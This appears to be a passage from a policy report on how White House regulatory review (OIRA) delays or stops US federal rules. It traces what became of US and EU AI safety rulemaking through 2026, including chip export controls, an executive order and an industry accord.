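Reviews at the Commission have also become faster. The 17 drafts that OIRA received and cleared in 2026 took 47 days on average. Counting only finished reviews doesn't explain the speedup here, because only three drafts from 2026 were still pending and the oldest had waited 46 days.

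The kind of rule is a likelier explanation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to overhaul its regulations on a tight schedule, and many of the 2026 drafts have titles beginning with "Modernizing". The National Law Review reported that OIRA had also promised to review deregulatory drafts within 28 or even 14 days. Only six of the 17 took 28 days or less, although the promise may not have covered all of them. OIRA took 11 days to clear a proposal on reusing safety reviews of reactors that other departments had authorized, and 211 days to clear one on fusion machines, which the Commission had started before the order.

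Two reviews at the Commission's average of 63 days would add about four months to a rule that previously had no White House review. That is probably the most the formal process adds, because the Commission's staff can work on other parts of a rule while they wait. Comparing whole rulemakings before and after 2025 would be better, but the president set the Commission new deadlines within months of imposing review. If its rules now come out sooner, much of the speedup will be due to the deadlines, and it will be hard to tell how much review slowed the rules.

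One rule in the tracker, the Commission's annual fee schedule, has already been through both reviews. OIRA took 22 days to review the proposal and 20 to review the final version, which together made up 35% of the 119 days from first submission to final clearance. OIRA reviewed this routine rule quickly, but the reviews still took up a much larger share of the time than the tenth that is typical of costly rules, because the Commission did everything else so fast.

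### What makes a review long

OIRA's workload is an obvious possible reason for long reviews. Political scientists Alexander Bolton, Rachel Augustine Potter and Sharece Thrower concluded in 2016 that reviews take longer when OIRA has too few staff for its workload. The yearly totals alone don't suggest this, since OIRA averaged 70 days per review in 2020, when it completed 669, and 137 days in 2013, when it completed 418. But completed reviews are a poor measure of workload, because OIRA completes few of them in any year when it holds drafts back.

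Since the early 1990s, OIRA has reviewed fewer rules and taken longer over each. Crews notes that reviews were shorter when there were many more of them, with 2,523 completed in 1991 in an average of 29 days. The White House order of 1993 largely explains the change, because it limited review to significant rules and so removed thousands of routine drafts that OIRA had presumably cleared quickly. But reviews of the remaining rules also became slower, from 31 days in 1994 to 78 in 2025.

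Elections delay reviews less regularly than Copeland's interviews might suggest. In the presidential election years of 2008, 2016 and 2020, the average review was no longer than in the year before. Researchers writing in the Cato Institute's magazine found that rulemaking as a whole speeds up in presidential election years, whichever party is in power, probably because officials want to finish before they leave. The 2012 slowdown came when a president was seeking a second term. Unlike an administration in its final year, his had good reason to wait, because it could expect to issue the same rules after the election.

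Controversy explains long reviews better than cost does. The same researchers wrote that few people dispute that expensive and controversial rules get closer scrutiny and take longer to clear, but OIRA's averages show that economically significant rules usually leave review sooner. A costly rule that the president wants can move quickly, while a cheap one can wait for years if departments disagree about it, as the nanomaterials proposal seems to have done.

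The effect of lobbying on review time is hard to separate from the effect of controversy. Companies and campaign groups ask for meetings about the drafts that matter most to them, and departments are likely to disagree about many of the same drafts. If reviews with many meetings last longer, the delay may come from the disagreement rather than the meetings. An AI safety rule would probably attract both lobbying and disagreement, which is a reason to expect a longer review than the average for its class.

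### Delay that the log does not record

Farber lists three ways OIRA can slow a rule. It can get involved behind the scenes before the formal process begins, lead an agency to spend time preparing its defences, or take a long time over the formal review. Data exist only for the formal review.

The officials Copeland interviewed described the first kind of delay. Agencies have discussed drafts informally with OIRA since the early 1980s, partly to schedule reviews. By 2013, according to the Center for Effective Government, some of these discussions had become extensive reviews lasting many months or even years. A fall in the official average review time could therefore mean that OIRA had become faster, or that it was doing more of the work before formal submission.

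Nobody has published a count of informal reviews, but their effect can be roughly illustrated. If informal review added six months to a costly rule, on top of the 115 days of formal review, OIRA would account for about 295 days, or 29% of an average rulemaking of 2.8 years. That is a large share, but the six months is only an assumption, and most of the time would still come from elsewhere.

A smaller delay comes after OIRA clears a rule, when the agency still has to publish it. The Cato researchers examined 491 economically significant final rules from 2004 to 2014 and found that publication took just under 17 days on average. The braking rule took 17 days. EPA averaged 45.9 days. Stuart Shapiro, who once worked at OIRA, attributed this to strategy, since an agency with controversial rules has the most to gain from choosing when to release them. Agencies can publish much faster if they want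 to. After the September 11 attacks, some rules appeared within hours of OIRA's approval.

Defensive preparation is the hardest delay to measure because it looks like ordinary work. An agency that expects OIRA to question its cost estimates may commission another study or analyze more alternatives before it submits anything. The log doesn't record this work, which may even shorten the formal review, so the official figures could make OIRA look like less of a burden when it is causing more work. But an agency that expects a lawsuit would have to do much of this work even without OIRA.

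## How many rules does review stop, and how many are never sent?

OIRA's log records how each review ended, so it gives a rough count of the rules that review has stopped. OIRA hardly ever rejects a draft outright, and agencies withdraw about one in twenty drafts in an ordinary year. But the log cannot include rules that agencies never wrote because they expected OIRA to object. Several researchers have looked for signs of such rules.

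### Returned and withdrawn drafts

Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA from 2007 to 2009, reports in *OIRA Past and Future* (2019) that, over the long run, agencies have withdrawn about 6% of the drafts they sent to OIRA, and it has returned fewer than 1%. More than 65% cleared with changes, including drafts in which the agency only made small edits to its own wording.

OIRA may have objected to some of the 99% of drafts it did not return. When OIRA returns a draft it must publish a letter explaining why, and Dudley recalls that agency heads often preferred withdrawing a rule to receiving a public rebuke. OIRA also has a reason to avoid returns. *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (Shaffer 2013) reports that officials told Curtis Copeland in 2013 that OIRA's reluctance to explain itself in public was one cause of long reviews. OIRA returned 14 drafts in 2001, under a new and unusually assertive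 head, then four in 2002 and no more than two in any later year of that administration. From 2017 to 2025 it returned none, out of roughly 4,300 reviews.

Withdrawals are therefore the better place to look for rules that review stopped. The table uses Ballotpedia's monthly counts of drafts that agencies withdrew during review.

| Year | Drafts withdrawn | Share of reviews that ended that year | Withdrawn in January |
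|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 37 | 16% | 30 |
| 2018 | 23 | 6% | 5 |
| 2019 | 27 | 6% | 3 |
| 2020 | 35 | 5% | 2 |
| 2021 | 90 | 18% | 67 |
| 2022 | 24 | 5% | 2 |
| 2023 | 21 | 4% | 0 |
| 2024 | 16 | 3% | 0 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19% | 71 |

The withdrawal rate appears to triple or quadruple whenever a new president takes office. The monthly counts don't show how many of the 71 withdrawals in January 2025 came after the inauguration on the 20th, but agencies withdrew at most five drafts in any January without a change of president. Outside the three inauguration Januaries, agencies withdrew just under 5% of drafts over the nine years.

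Even 5% overstates how often a withdrawal ends a rule, because the agency may revise the draft and resubmit it. But most rules go through review twice, and at the ordinary rate each time, the chance of at least one withdrawal would be about 10%. The chance is probably higher for a contested AI safety rule, since the average includes many routine rules that nobody wants to stop.

### Two chemical rules withdrawn in 2013

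The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gives EPA power over industrial chemicals. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, by September 2009 the agency had restricted or banned only five existing chemicals and required tests on another 200, while 20,000 more had come onto the market. That December, EPA announced that it would draw up its first list of "chemicals of concern".

The draft that reached OIRA on 12 May 2010 would have listed bisphenol A, which is found in many plastic bottles, along with a group of plastic softeners called phthalates and a group of flame retardants. Denison (2013) explains in *Stymied at every turn* that listing would have let EPA obtain and publish more information about the chemicals without restricting them. At the end of 2011 EPA sent OIRA a second draft, which would have stopped companies from treating the health and safety studies they submit on new chemicals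 as confidential. A rule requiring AI developers to publish their safety tests would raise much the same dispute over confidentiality.

The chemical industry lobbied hard against both drafts. OIRA held eight meetings about the list, six with companies and industry groups and one with health and environmental groups, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Chemicals of concern list stuck at OMB*. EPA withdrew the two drafts in early September 2013, when they had been at OIRA for 1,213 and 619 days. EPA had never been able to publish either as a proposal, so the public had no chance to comment.

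EPA told HuffPost that the rules were "no longer necessary" because it was already evaluating chemicals and opening up information in other ways. It also worried that companies would submit fewer studies if they could keep less of them confidential. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, welcomed the decision in *ACC Comments On EPA Withdrawal Of Two TSCA-Related Proposals* (2013). Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, which had supported the rules, presumed EPA had given up because OIRA was never going to let it propose them. OIRA did not publish its reasons.

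EPA's explanation is partly true. Even Denison describes EPA's other work, including plans for each chemical on the proposed list. But that work didn't replace the list, and public comment is meant to settle questions such as whether companies would submit fewer studies. The timing also points to OIRA. Its new head was trying to clear old reviews, and the number lasting more than a year fell from 51 in mid-May to 27 in mid-September. Shaffer, a colleague of Denison's, notes that part of this drop came from withdrawals, including these two.

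EPA would very likely have published both proposals if OIRA had cleared them within 90 days, and in that sense review stopped them. It is less clear that they would have survived without OIRA. The same president had appointed the heads of EPA and OIRA, and if the White House disliked the rules, it could have told EPA directly. Dudley defends OIRA by arguing that without it, White House officials would still intervene in rules but would disclose less about it.

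### Withdrawals that review did not cause

OIRA's log doesn't record why a draft rule was withdrawn, but the date and the rule's stage at withdrawal can suggest the reason. A draft withdrawn within days of an inauguration, after a short review, was almost certainly withdrawn because the president changed. A draft withdrawn mid-term after years at OIRA was more likely stopped by review.

Some rules are stopped after OIRA has cleared them. Febrizio (2022) counted documents that agencies filed for publication in the Federal Register and then withdrew during a change of president. These withdrawals stopped significant rules from the outgoing administration, which OIRA would normally have reviewed already. An agency can also abandon a rule after publishing the proposal. In May 2018, EPA formally withdrew a group of proposals, some of them under the chemicals law, because it no longer intended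 to finish them (EPA, 2018). Those proposals and the withdrawal notice were public.

Withdrawals during review are much harder to judge from outside. Heinzerling complains in *A Pen, a Phone, and the US Code* that the White House handles its delays and effective vetoes mostly in secret. Dudley replies that officials need to speak frankly to each other, and that an office that later criticized a rule in public could not negotiate over it in good faith. OIRA made an exception in 2008, when EPA wanted to ask the public about regulating greenhouse gases and other departments objected. It let EPA publish its draft without review, alongside letters from four cabinet secretaries and the heads of four other executive offices explaining their concerns. Dudley thinks doing this routinely would be unwieldy, but it might suit an early notice about AI, where an agency is only asking for information and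 the disagreements would be informative.

### Rules that agencies never send

An agency that expects OIRA to block a rule may not bother to write it. Studies of published proposals cannot detect this, so the Interior Department's record of finishing nearly nine in ten of its proposals does not show how often it happens.

The events of 2012 suggest that agencies can hold back drafts on a large scale. According to Copeland's study, the White House was limiting agencies to rules that were absolutely necessary, for example to meet a court deadline, or that they could show were uncontroversial. OIRA completed 316 fewer reviews that year than the year before. Part of the drop came from drafts that OIRA was holding and part presumably came from drafts that agencies had kept back, but the total doesn't show how many were of each kind.

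Agencies might also understate a rule's cost to keep it below the $100 million threshold. If so, one would expect an unusual number of estimates just under the line. *OIRA Avoidance* (Cohen, 2011), sometimes taken as evidence of this, uses a different test. It takes economically significant rules that OIRA reviewed between 2000 and 2010 and checks whether the agency classified them that way when it first listed them. At EPA, 16 of 78 had started out in a lower class or with their significance undetermined, as had 4 of 22 at the Interior Department and 3 of 10 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

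Cohen concludes only that agencies may sometimes understate costs. He acknowledges that a rule can grow during drafting and that agencies and OIRA can honestly disagree about its cost. EPA also overstated the significance of five rules. Cohen could find only the rules that OIRA caught, so an agency that succeeded in avoiding review would not appear in his figures.

The two former OIRA officials whom Cohen interviewed disagreed. Donald Arbuckle thought that agencies acted strategically, and that EPA was especially good at it. Sally Katzen, who headed OIRA from 1993 to 1998, thought most cases were mistakes. She remembered checking the outstanding rules in 1993 and finding few with estimates near $100 million, which is the closest the study comes to testing for estimates just below that threshold. But she was recalling this 17 years later, and those estimates predated the current White House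 order.

Keeping cost estimates low to avoid review matters less for frontier AI rules, because OIRA could review a novel rule whatever its cost. A low estimate would spare the agency only the full cost-benefit analysis.

Acs and Cameron (2013) ran a broader test in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect*. They counted the rules that 25 agencies started between 1995 and 2010 and measured how often OIRA reviewed each agency's important rules. If review discourages agencies from starting rules, those that OIRA reviews more often should start fewer costly rules than otherwise expected. This approach can detect that rules are missing without identifying which ones.

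The effect of review is hard to isolate, mainly because a president who dislikes regulation usually tightens review and also appoints agency heads who want fewer rules. Acs and Cameron separated the two by including seven independent agencies, whose leaders the president appointed but whose rules OIRA did not then review. They found no evidence that review reduced the number of costly rules, even at agencies such as EPA that OIRA had clearly singled out under President George W. Bush. Agencies did start fewer of the smaller rules under Bush, apparently because of his appointments.

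Acs and Cameron's estimate of review's effect on costly rules was negative (−1.83), but its standard error was larger (2.05), so the data are compatible with no effect or with a substantial one. Agencies under closer review started more of the smaller rules, as one would expect if they were splitting large rules into pieces. But they did not start significantly fewer large ones, and the increase in smaller rules shrank by almost half and lost statistical significance once Acs and Cameron set aside rules with legal deadlines. A count of rules also misses changes in content, since an agency that weakened a rule to get it through OIRA would still have started one rule.

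Agencies can also use timing to avoid close review. *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (Nou 2013) offers a theory of how agencies protect themselves from the White House and predicts what they will do around a change of president. One tactic in this literature is to send many rules in an administration's last days, when OIRA is too busy to look closely. This is risky. More reviews ended in January 2021 than in any other month from 2017 to 2025, but about half of them (67 of 132) ended in withdrawal. Sending rules earlier seems to work better. In April 2024 OIRA finished 99 reviews, and agencies withdrew none of those drafts.

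Agencies can have incentives to cooperate with review as well as to evade it (Mendelson and Wiener 2014). Arbuckle told Cohen that a well-analyzed rule is easier to defend in court and before Congress. A new AI regulator expecting lawsuits might want OIRA's economists to find a rule's weak points before it is challenged.

### Other ways to make policy

An agency that wants to avoid a rulemaking can often pursue the same aim by other means:

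- Guidance tells companies how the agency reads the law or what it regards as good practice. It does not bind them, but critics fear, as Parrillo explains, that officials apply it so rigidly that companies have to follow it.
- Enforcement means bringing a case against one company under an existing law, which warns others about what the agency will not accept.
- An order binds a particular company after a formal proceeding. OIRA does not review these, but the proceedings are slow and expensive.
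- In a voluntary agreement a company promises to do something, such as sharing test results, and usually faces no penalty if it stops.

EPA did some of this with chemicals, relying on assessments and action plans in place of the list.

Legal scholars had long suspected that agencies were turning to guidance to escape the burden of rulemaking, including OIRA review, as Jotwell recounts. Raso's *Strategic or Sincere* (2010) tested this on a large scale and found that agency leaders did not use guidance strategically, to push ideological policies, or in large quantities. His data on the volume of guidance, which ran from 1996 to 2006, make this fairly persuasive. The White House did not extend the review order to guidance until 2007, so agencies had a clear way around OIRA and apparently made little use of it. But the data cover only guidance ranked as significant, and they count a minor clarification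 the same as a document that reshapes an industry.

OIRA now reviews significant guidance as well, so enforcement and voluntary agreements are the easier ways for an agency to avoid review. Both are quick to start, but enforcement depends on an existing law that covers the conduct, and a developer can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient.

### Counting delayed safety rules

Using OIRA's log to count the AI safety rules that review has delayed would wrongly include some drafts and miss others. The count would include some drafts that were withdrawn because a new president had dropped them or the agency was about to send a better version. It would also understate some losses. The log stopped counting the delay to EPA's chemical list at 1,213 days, as though the delay had ended, but the rule never appeared. Withdrawing the draft also removed it from the backlog, which made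 OIRA look faster. A draft that the agency had weakened in advance might clear in a month and count as a success.

These errors would matter little in a count of thousands of rules, but there are only a few AI safety rules to count, so one or two missing drafts could change the result.

A better count would start with agencies' published plans for new rules, statutory deadlines and petitions, and follow each item until it took effect or was abandoned. EPA's list would then count as a rule announced in December 2009 and abandoned nearly four years later. This count would still miss rules that officials dropped before announcing them.

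## What became of US federal AI safety rules?

No federal agency is enforcing a general safety rule for frontier models. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department and the SEC proposed or issued three ambitious rules on AI, and President Trump and his appointees dropped all three in 2025. In 2026 the administration began to control the release of some models anyway, through letters, private requests and an unpublished framework. Centralized review played little visible part in any of this.

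| Rule | Main dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Health department rule on algorithm transparency | Proposed 18 April 2023, published as final 9 January 2024 | Completed, but the department proposed removing the AI provisions in December 2025 |
| SEC rule on predictive software used by brokers and advisers | Proposed 26 July 2023 | SEC withdrew it on 12 June 2025 |
| Commerce rule on reporting by AI developers | Proposed 11 September 2024 | Never finished; Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025 |
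| Commerce rule on AI chip exports | In effect from 13 January 2025 | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| Commerce rule easing chip sales to China | Published as final 15 January 2026 | Completed |
| Replacement for the 2025 chip export rule | Reached OIRA 26 February 2026 | Commerce withdrew it on 13 March, after 15 days |

### Reporting by AI developers

The Commerce proposal came closest to a safety rule for frontier models. In October 2023 Biden ordered the department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any model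 released by then had used.

Commerce published its proposal 317 days later. The proposal would have required quarterly reports. The department had run a pilot survey of developers earlier in 2024, so it did not need a finished rule to start collecting information.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. The average OIRA review that year took 81 days. At that pace, Commerce would have had about three weeks to read the comments, revise the text and publish it. OIRA might have moved faster because the president had ordered the rule, but a review of ordinary length could have kept Commerce from finishing it before the change of government.

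Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and the Commerce Department never issued a final rule. The change of president was the immediate cause. Procedure also contributed, because the department had almost fifteen months between the order and the inauguration and did not finish. But it took 317 days to propose the rule, which is quick for a high-stakes proposal. EPA took nearly four years on average to propose its air pollution rules.

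A finished rule would probably have faced a legal challenge too. Republicans and the industry saw Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

### The AI chip export rule

Companies train frontier models on advanced chips, so a government that controls who can buy the chips has some control over who can build the models. Commerce's January 2025 rule required licenses to export these chips. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

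Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, with public comment afterwards. Export rules are largely exempt from the usual notice-and-comment requirements. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Although the rule was finished in time, Commerce announced in a press release on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a lower tier. Nvidia and Oracle had publicly attacked the rule, so lobbying may have helped end it. But the new administration had also promised to remove barriers to AI, and it is hard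 to tell how much persuading it needed.

Commerce did not follow the normal steps for repealing a rule. On 12 May 2026, GAO found that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury says the chip rule therefore remains legally in effect. If so, the United States has a binding control on the weights of frontier models but does not enforce it.

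The administration had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed a stricter worldwide licensing system among the possibilities. Commerce sent OIRA a draft final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows OIRA's log. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

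This is the only AI draft in the record that visibly stopped during centralized review. It stopped after 15 days, so review had hardly delayed it. Another department or a White House office may have objected, or Commerce may have sent the draft too early. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary, even though the draft had been submitted as a final rule.

The same bureau had just shown it could finish a chip rule quickly. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to China. Commerce published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) 38 days later. Under the revision, Commerce reviews license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

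### A rule outside OIRA review

The SEC's proposal shows what happened to an ambitious AI rule that OIRA did not review. In 2023 the SEC could still publish a proposal without White House clearance. The rule covered software that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or steer their customers' behavior. Firms would have had to identify cases where the software put their interests ahead of the customer's, then remove the conflict or neutralize its effect. The rule was meant to protect investors and did not address dangerous models.

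The SEC's rule still failed. Financial firms objected that the proposal's definition of the technology could cover ordinary spreadsheets. In 2024 the SEC planned to publish a revised proposal, which would have required another round of comments, but it had not done so when Biden left office, 544 days after the original proposal. The SEC's new leadership withdrew the original in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals.

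The rule was not finished in a year and a half, even without centralized review, which would have added to the delay. The causes were industry opposition, a proposal that needed rewriting and a change of president.

### The rule that agencies completed

The health department did finish its rule, in under nine months from proposal to publication. It covers electronic health record software with predictive tools, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of a dangerous infection. Developers who want the department's certification must tell doctors and hospitals how such a tool was built and tested, including whether anyone checked it for fairness.

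The department released the final text 176 days after comments closed. That period included both the department's work on the comments and OIRA's second review, so review cannot have delayed the rule for long.

Several conditions favored this rule. Congress had given the department clear power over certification in 2016, and most hospitals already used certified software because Medicare pays them less without it. The department also started early enough in Biden's term to finish a year before he left. Because the rule was already final, the 2025 administration needed a new rulemaking to remove the AI provisions, and it proposed removing them in December 2025.

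A rule on frontier models would have had few of these advantages. No certification program for them existed, and no statute required an agency to create one.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and officials began to discuss safety reviews for new models. By May the discussion had stalled. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process like drug approval, but other officials quickly played this down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* also describes a dispute over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should run the tests. Commerce's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published new agreements with developers and had to take the page down within days. A draft rule would have run into the same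 disagreements at OIRA.

The White House chose an executive order, which does not go through OIRA review. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe a leaked draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", a threshold the National Security Agency (NSA) would set through classified tests. The developer could also give officials and selected partners early access for up to 90 days to find and fix vulnerabilities. Participation would be voluntary, and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

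Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of company executives, but the White House canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. He reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary system would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead.

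Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. The main change cut early access from 90 days to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order kept the voluntary design and the NSA's classified tests, and gave officials until 1 August to produce a framework.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order did not define the "trusted partners" who would receive models early or limit how long their privileged access could last. The government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to these partners indefinitely.

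### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from public use, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality.

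Commerce was able to act in a day because existing export regulations let it tell a company by letter that a particular product needs a license. It did not have to write a new rule, consult the public or send anything to OIRA.

The letter followed a warning from Amazon that users could jailbreak a model, meaning get around its safeguards. The government and the industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. A source told Axios that a framework for judging jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. Biden's order had required developers to share the results of tests for this weakness, so ending that requirement may have left the government with less warning.

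Commerce lifted the restriction on 1 July, after 19 days (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). By then the letter had probably influenced another company. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release, but the White House denied approving or disapproving anything.

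The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though the June order disclaimed it. Conner wrote both that article and the one on the order's open questions, and the Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes much of what Trump does. Still, the sequence of events supports the argument, because a company that had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market would find it hard to treat a request as optional.

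### The framework and the September accord

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official announced in early August that the framework was final. The White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, and on 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records (60 pages). The government's index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but the article links to the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

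On 29 September Trump signed two documents. One was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which mostly changes vocabulary, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

The other was a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some already did parts of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only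 a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Slow procedure, or no wish for rules?

Much of this record fits the ossification hypothesis, which predicts that agencies will turn to informal substitutes for rulemaking. The government produced its framework 59 days after the June order, less time than the average OIRA review took in 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that federal AI policy in 2025 came mainly through executive orders, guidance and interim rules. Just Security also sees the June order as part of a habit of bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

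But officials did not give delay as their reason. In May, Trump objected that the order might hurt America's lead, and one source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". On the day of the accord, he promised never to stifle the technology, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The June order also ruled out mandatory licensing, whether through a fast or a slow process.

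The administration's treatment of existing rules is stronger evidence than what its officials said. Commerce abandoned the chip export rule even though it had already been through the review that supposedly makes rulemaking too slow. The administration also opposed state AI laws, which it would not have had to write. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge them in court. Earlier that year, Congress had rejected a moratorium on such laws that he backed.

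Commerce also had a fast way to make binding rules. In August 2022 it sent letters to the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD restricting their sales of advanced chips to China, and about six weeks later it published a rule that applied similar limits to everyone. In 2026 it sent the letter to Anthropic, then lifted the restriction without replacing it with a general rule.

But export powers would not have been enough for a full safety rule. They let Commerce control transfers to foreigners, which in practice can take a model off the market, but they do not obviously let it require safety tests of a model sold only to Americans. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system without a basis in statute. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate open-weight models, whose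 weights anyone can download. Even an administration that wanted binding rules might therefore have had to wait for Congress, and abolishing OIRA review would not have helped.

In 2025 and 2026, the administration seems to have wanted power over particular releases without committing itself to general rules. It forced one company's models off the market and got another to delay a launch, so it was not indifferent to the risks. Under a published rule, every developer would have known what to expect and had grounds to sue if officials departed from it. Just Security suggests that the leading companies may also prefer the informal arrangement, since they have access to the White House that smaller rivals lack.

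Slow procedure explains more of what happened under Biden, whose administration wanted the reporting rule but ran out of time to finish it. In May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the government would have to improvise in a crisis. The government sent Anthropic the letter less than three weeks later.

This evidence cannot rule out that officials in 2026 dismissed rulemaking early because they expected it to take years. Officials seldom announce such decisions. The government was also short of staff who could write a good rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

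### Is a frontier AI rule at OIRA now?

There is no sign of a federal AI safety rule. The replacement chip rule is the only one of these drafts known to have reached OIRA in 2026, and it left in March. The June order, the framework and the accord did not require any agency to propose a rule.

The November elections may change this. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's outlook, expects hearings, subpoenas and a sharp rise in legislative activity from January. Members have already introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. In 2027 Congress might pass the kind of detailed statute that sped up the rules of 2010 to 2012. But Trump, who does not want such rules, can block any bill without two-thirds support in both houses, and his appointees would write the rules under any that became law.

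## Have governments with a different gate, or none, made AI rules faster?

The European Union, California and China have each finished at least one major set of AI rules. EU officials had to get an impact assessment past a review board before they could propose a law. California's privacy agency faced an economic check before it proposed its rules and a legal check before they became final. China's internet regulator was by far the fastest, and it seems to have faced no formal check by a central office before publication. But in Europe and California the checks took only about 5% to 8% of the time. Most of the delay came from consultation, negotiation and the time companies got to comply.

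### The EU's check on the AI Act

The AI Act covers uses of AI from hiring software to medical devices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began preparatory work in 2018 by setting up a group of 52 experts, according to its impact assessment for the law.

The EU's check focuses more on that impact assessment than on the legal text. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a Commission body, examines the quality of each draft assessment. A proposal with an assessment needs a positive opinion from the Board before the commissioners can adopt it, according to the European Commission. After two negative opinions, only a Commission vice-president can take the proposal further.

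The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) gave two opinions on the AI Act. Commission staff submitted a draft assessment on 18 November 2020, and the Board rejected it after a meeting on 16 December. It found that the draft did not explain how the law would fit with a planned initiative on liability, left out some of the options, and did not show whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board also asked how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty. The same question would apply to almost any AI rule designed to be updated often.

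The staff submitted a new version on 23 February 2021, and by 22 March the Board had given it a positive opinion, which let the proposal go ahead. The Board still thought that the cost figures lacked clear sources. The staff had estimated one-off costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for each AI application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. They had listed the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "Not quantifiable".

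The check took 124 days, and for 69 of them the Commission's staff were rewriting the assessment. The Commission published its proposal a month later, on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The check therefore took about 5% or 6% of the time between 2018 and the Act's entry into force. In practice it took longer, because the staff also had to write the assessment, but no record separates that work from the rest of the preparation.

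### Duties for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and put no duties on developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can adapt to almost any use. Member states had begun to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made it urgent. The European Parliament added duties for such models to its version of the law in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled the final form that December.

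The Commission prepared no new impact assessment for these duties. The Board did not review them, because it examines the Commission's proposals and not legislators' later amendments. The EU therefore wrote its rules for frontier models without the check it had applied to the rest of the law.

Even so, 976 days passed between the release of ChatGPT and 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply. Legislators took 374 days to reach a deal. Final drafting, votes and publication took another 236 days, and developers then had a year to prepare. The additions were quick by EU standards because legislators put them into a bill that was already more than a year and a half old when ChatGPT appeared, instead of starting a separate bill on general-purpose models.

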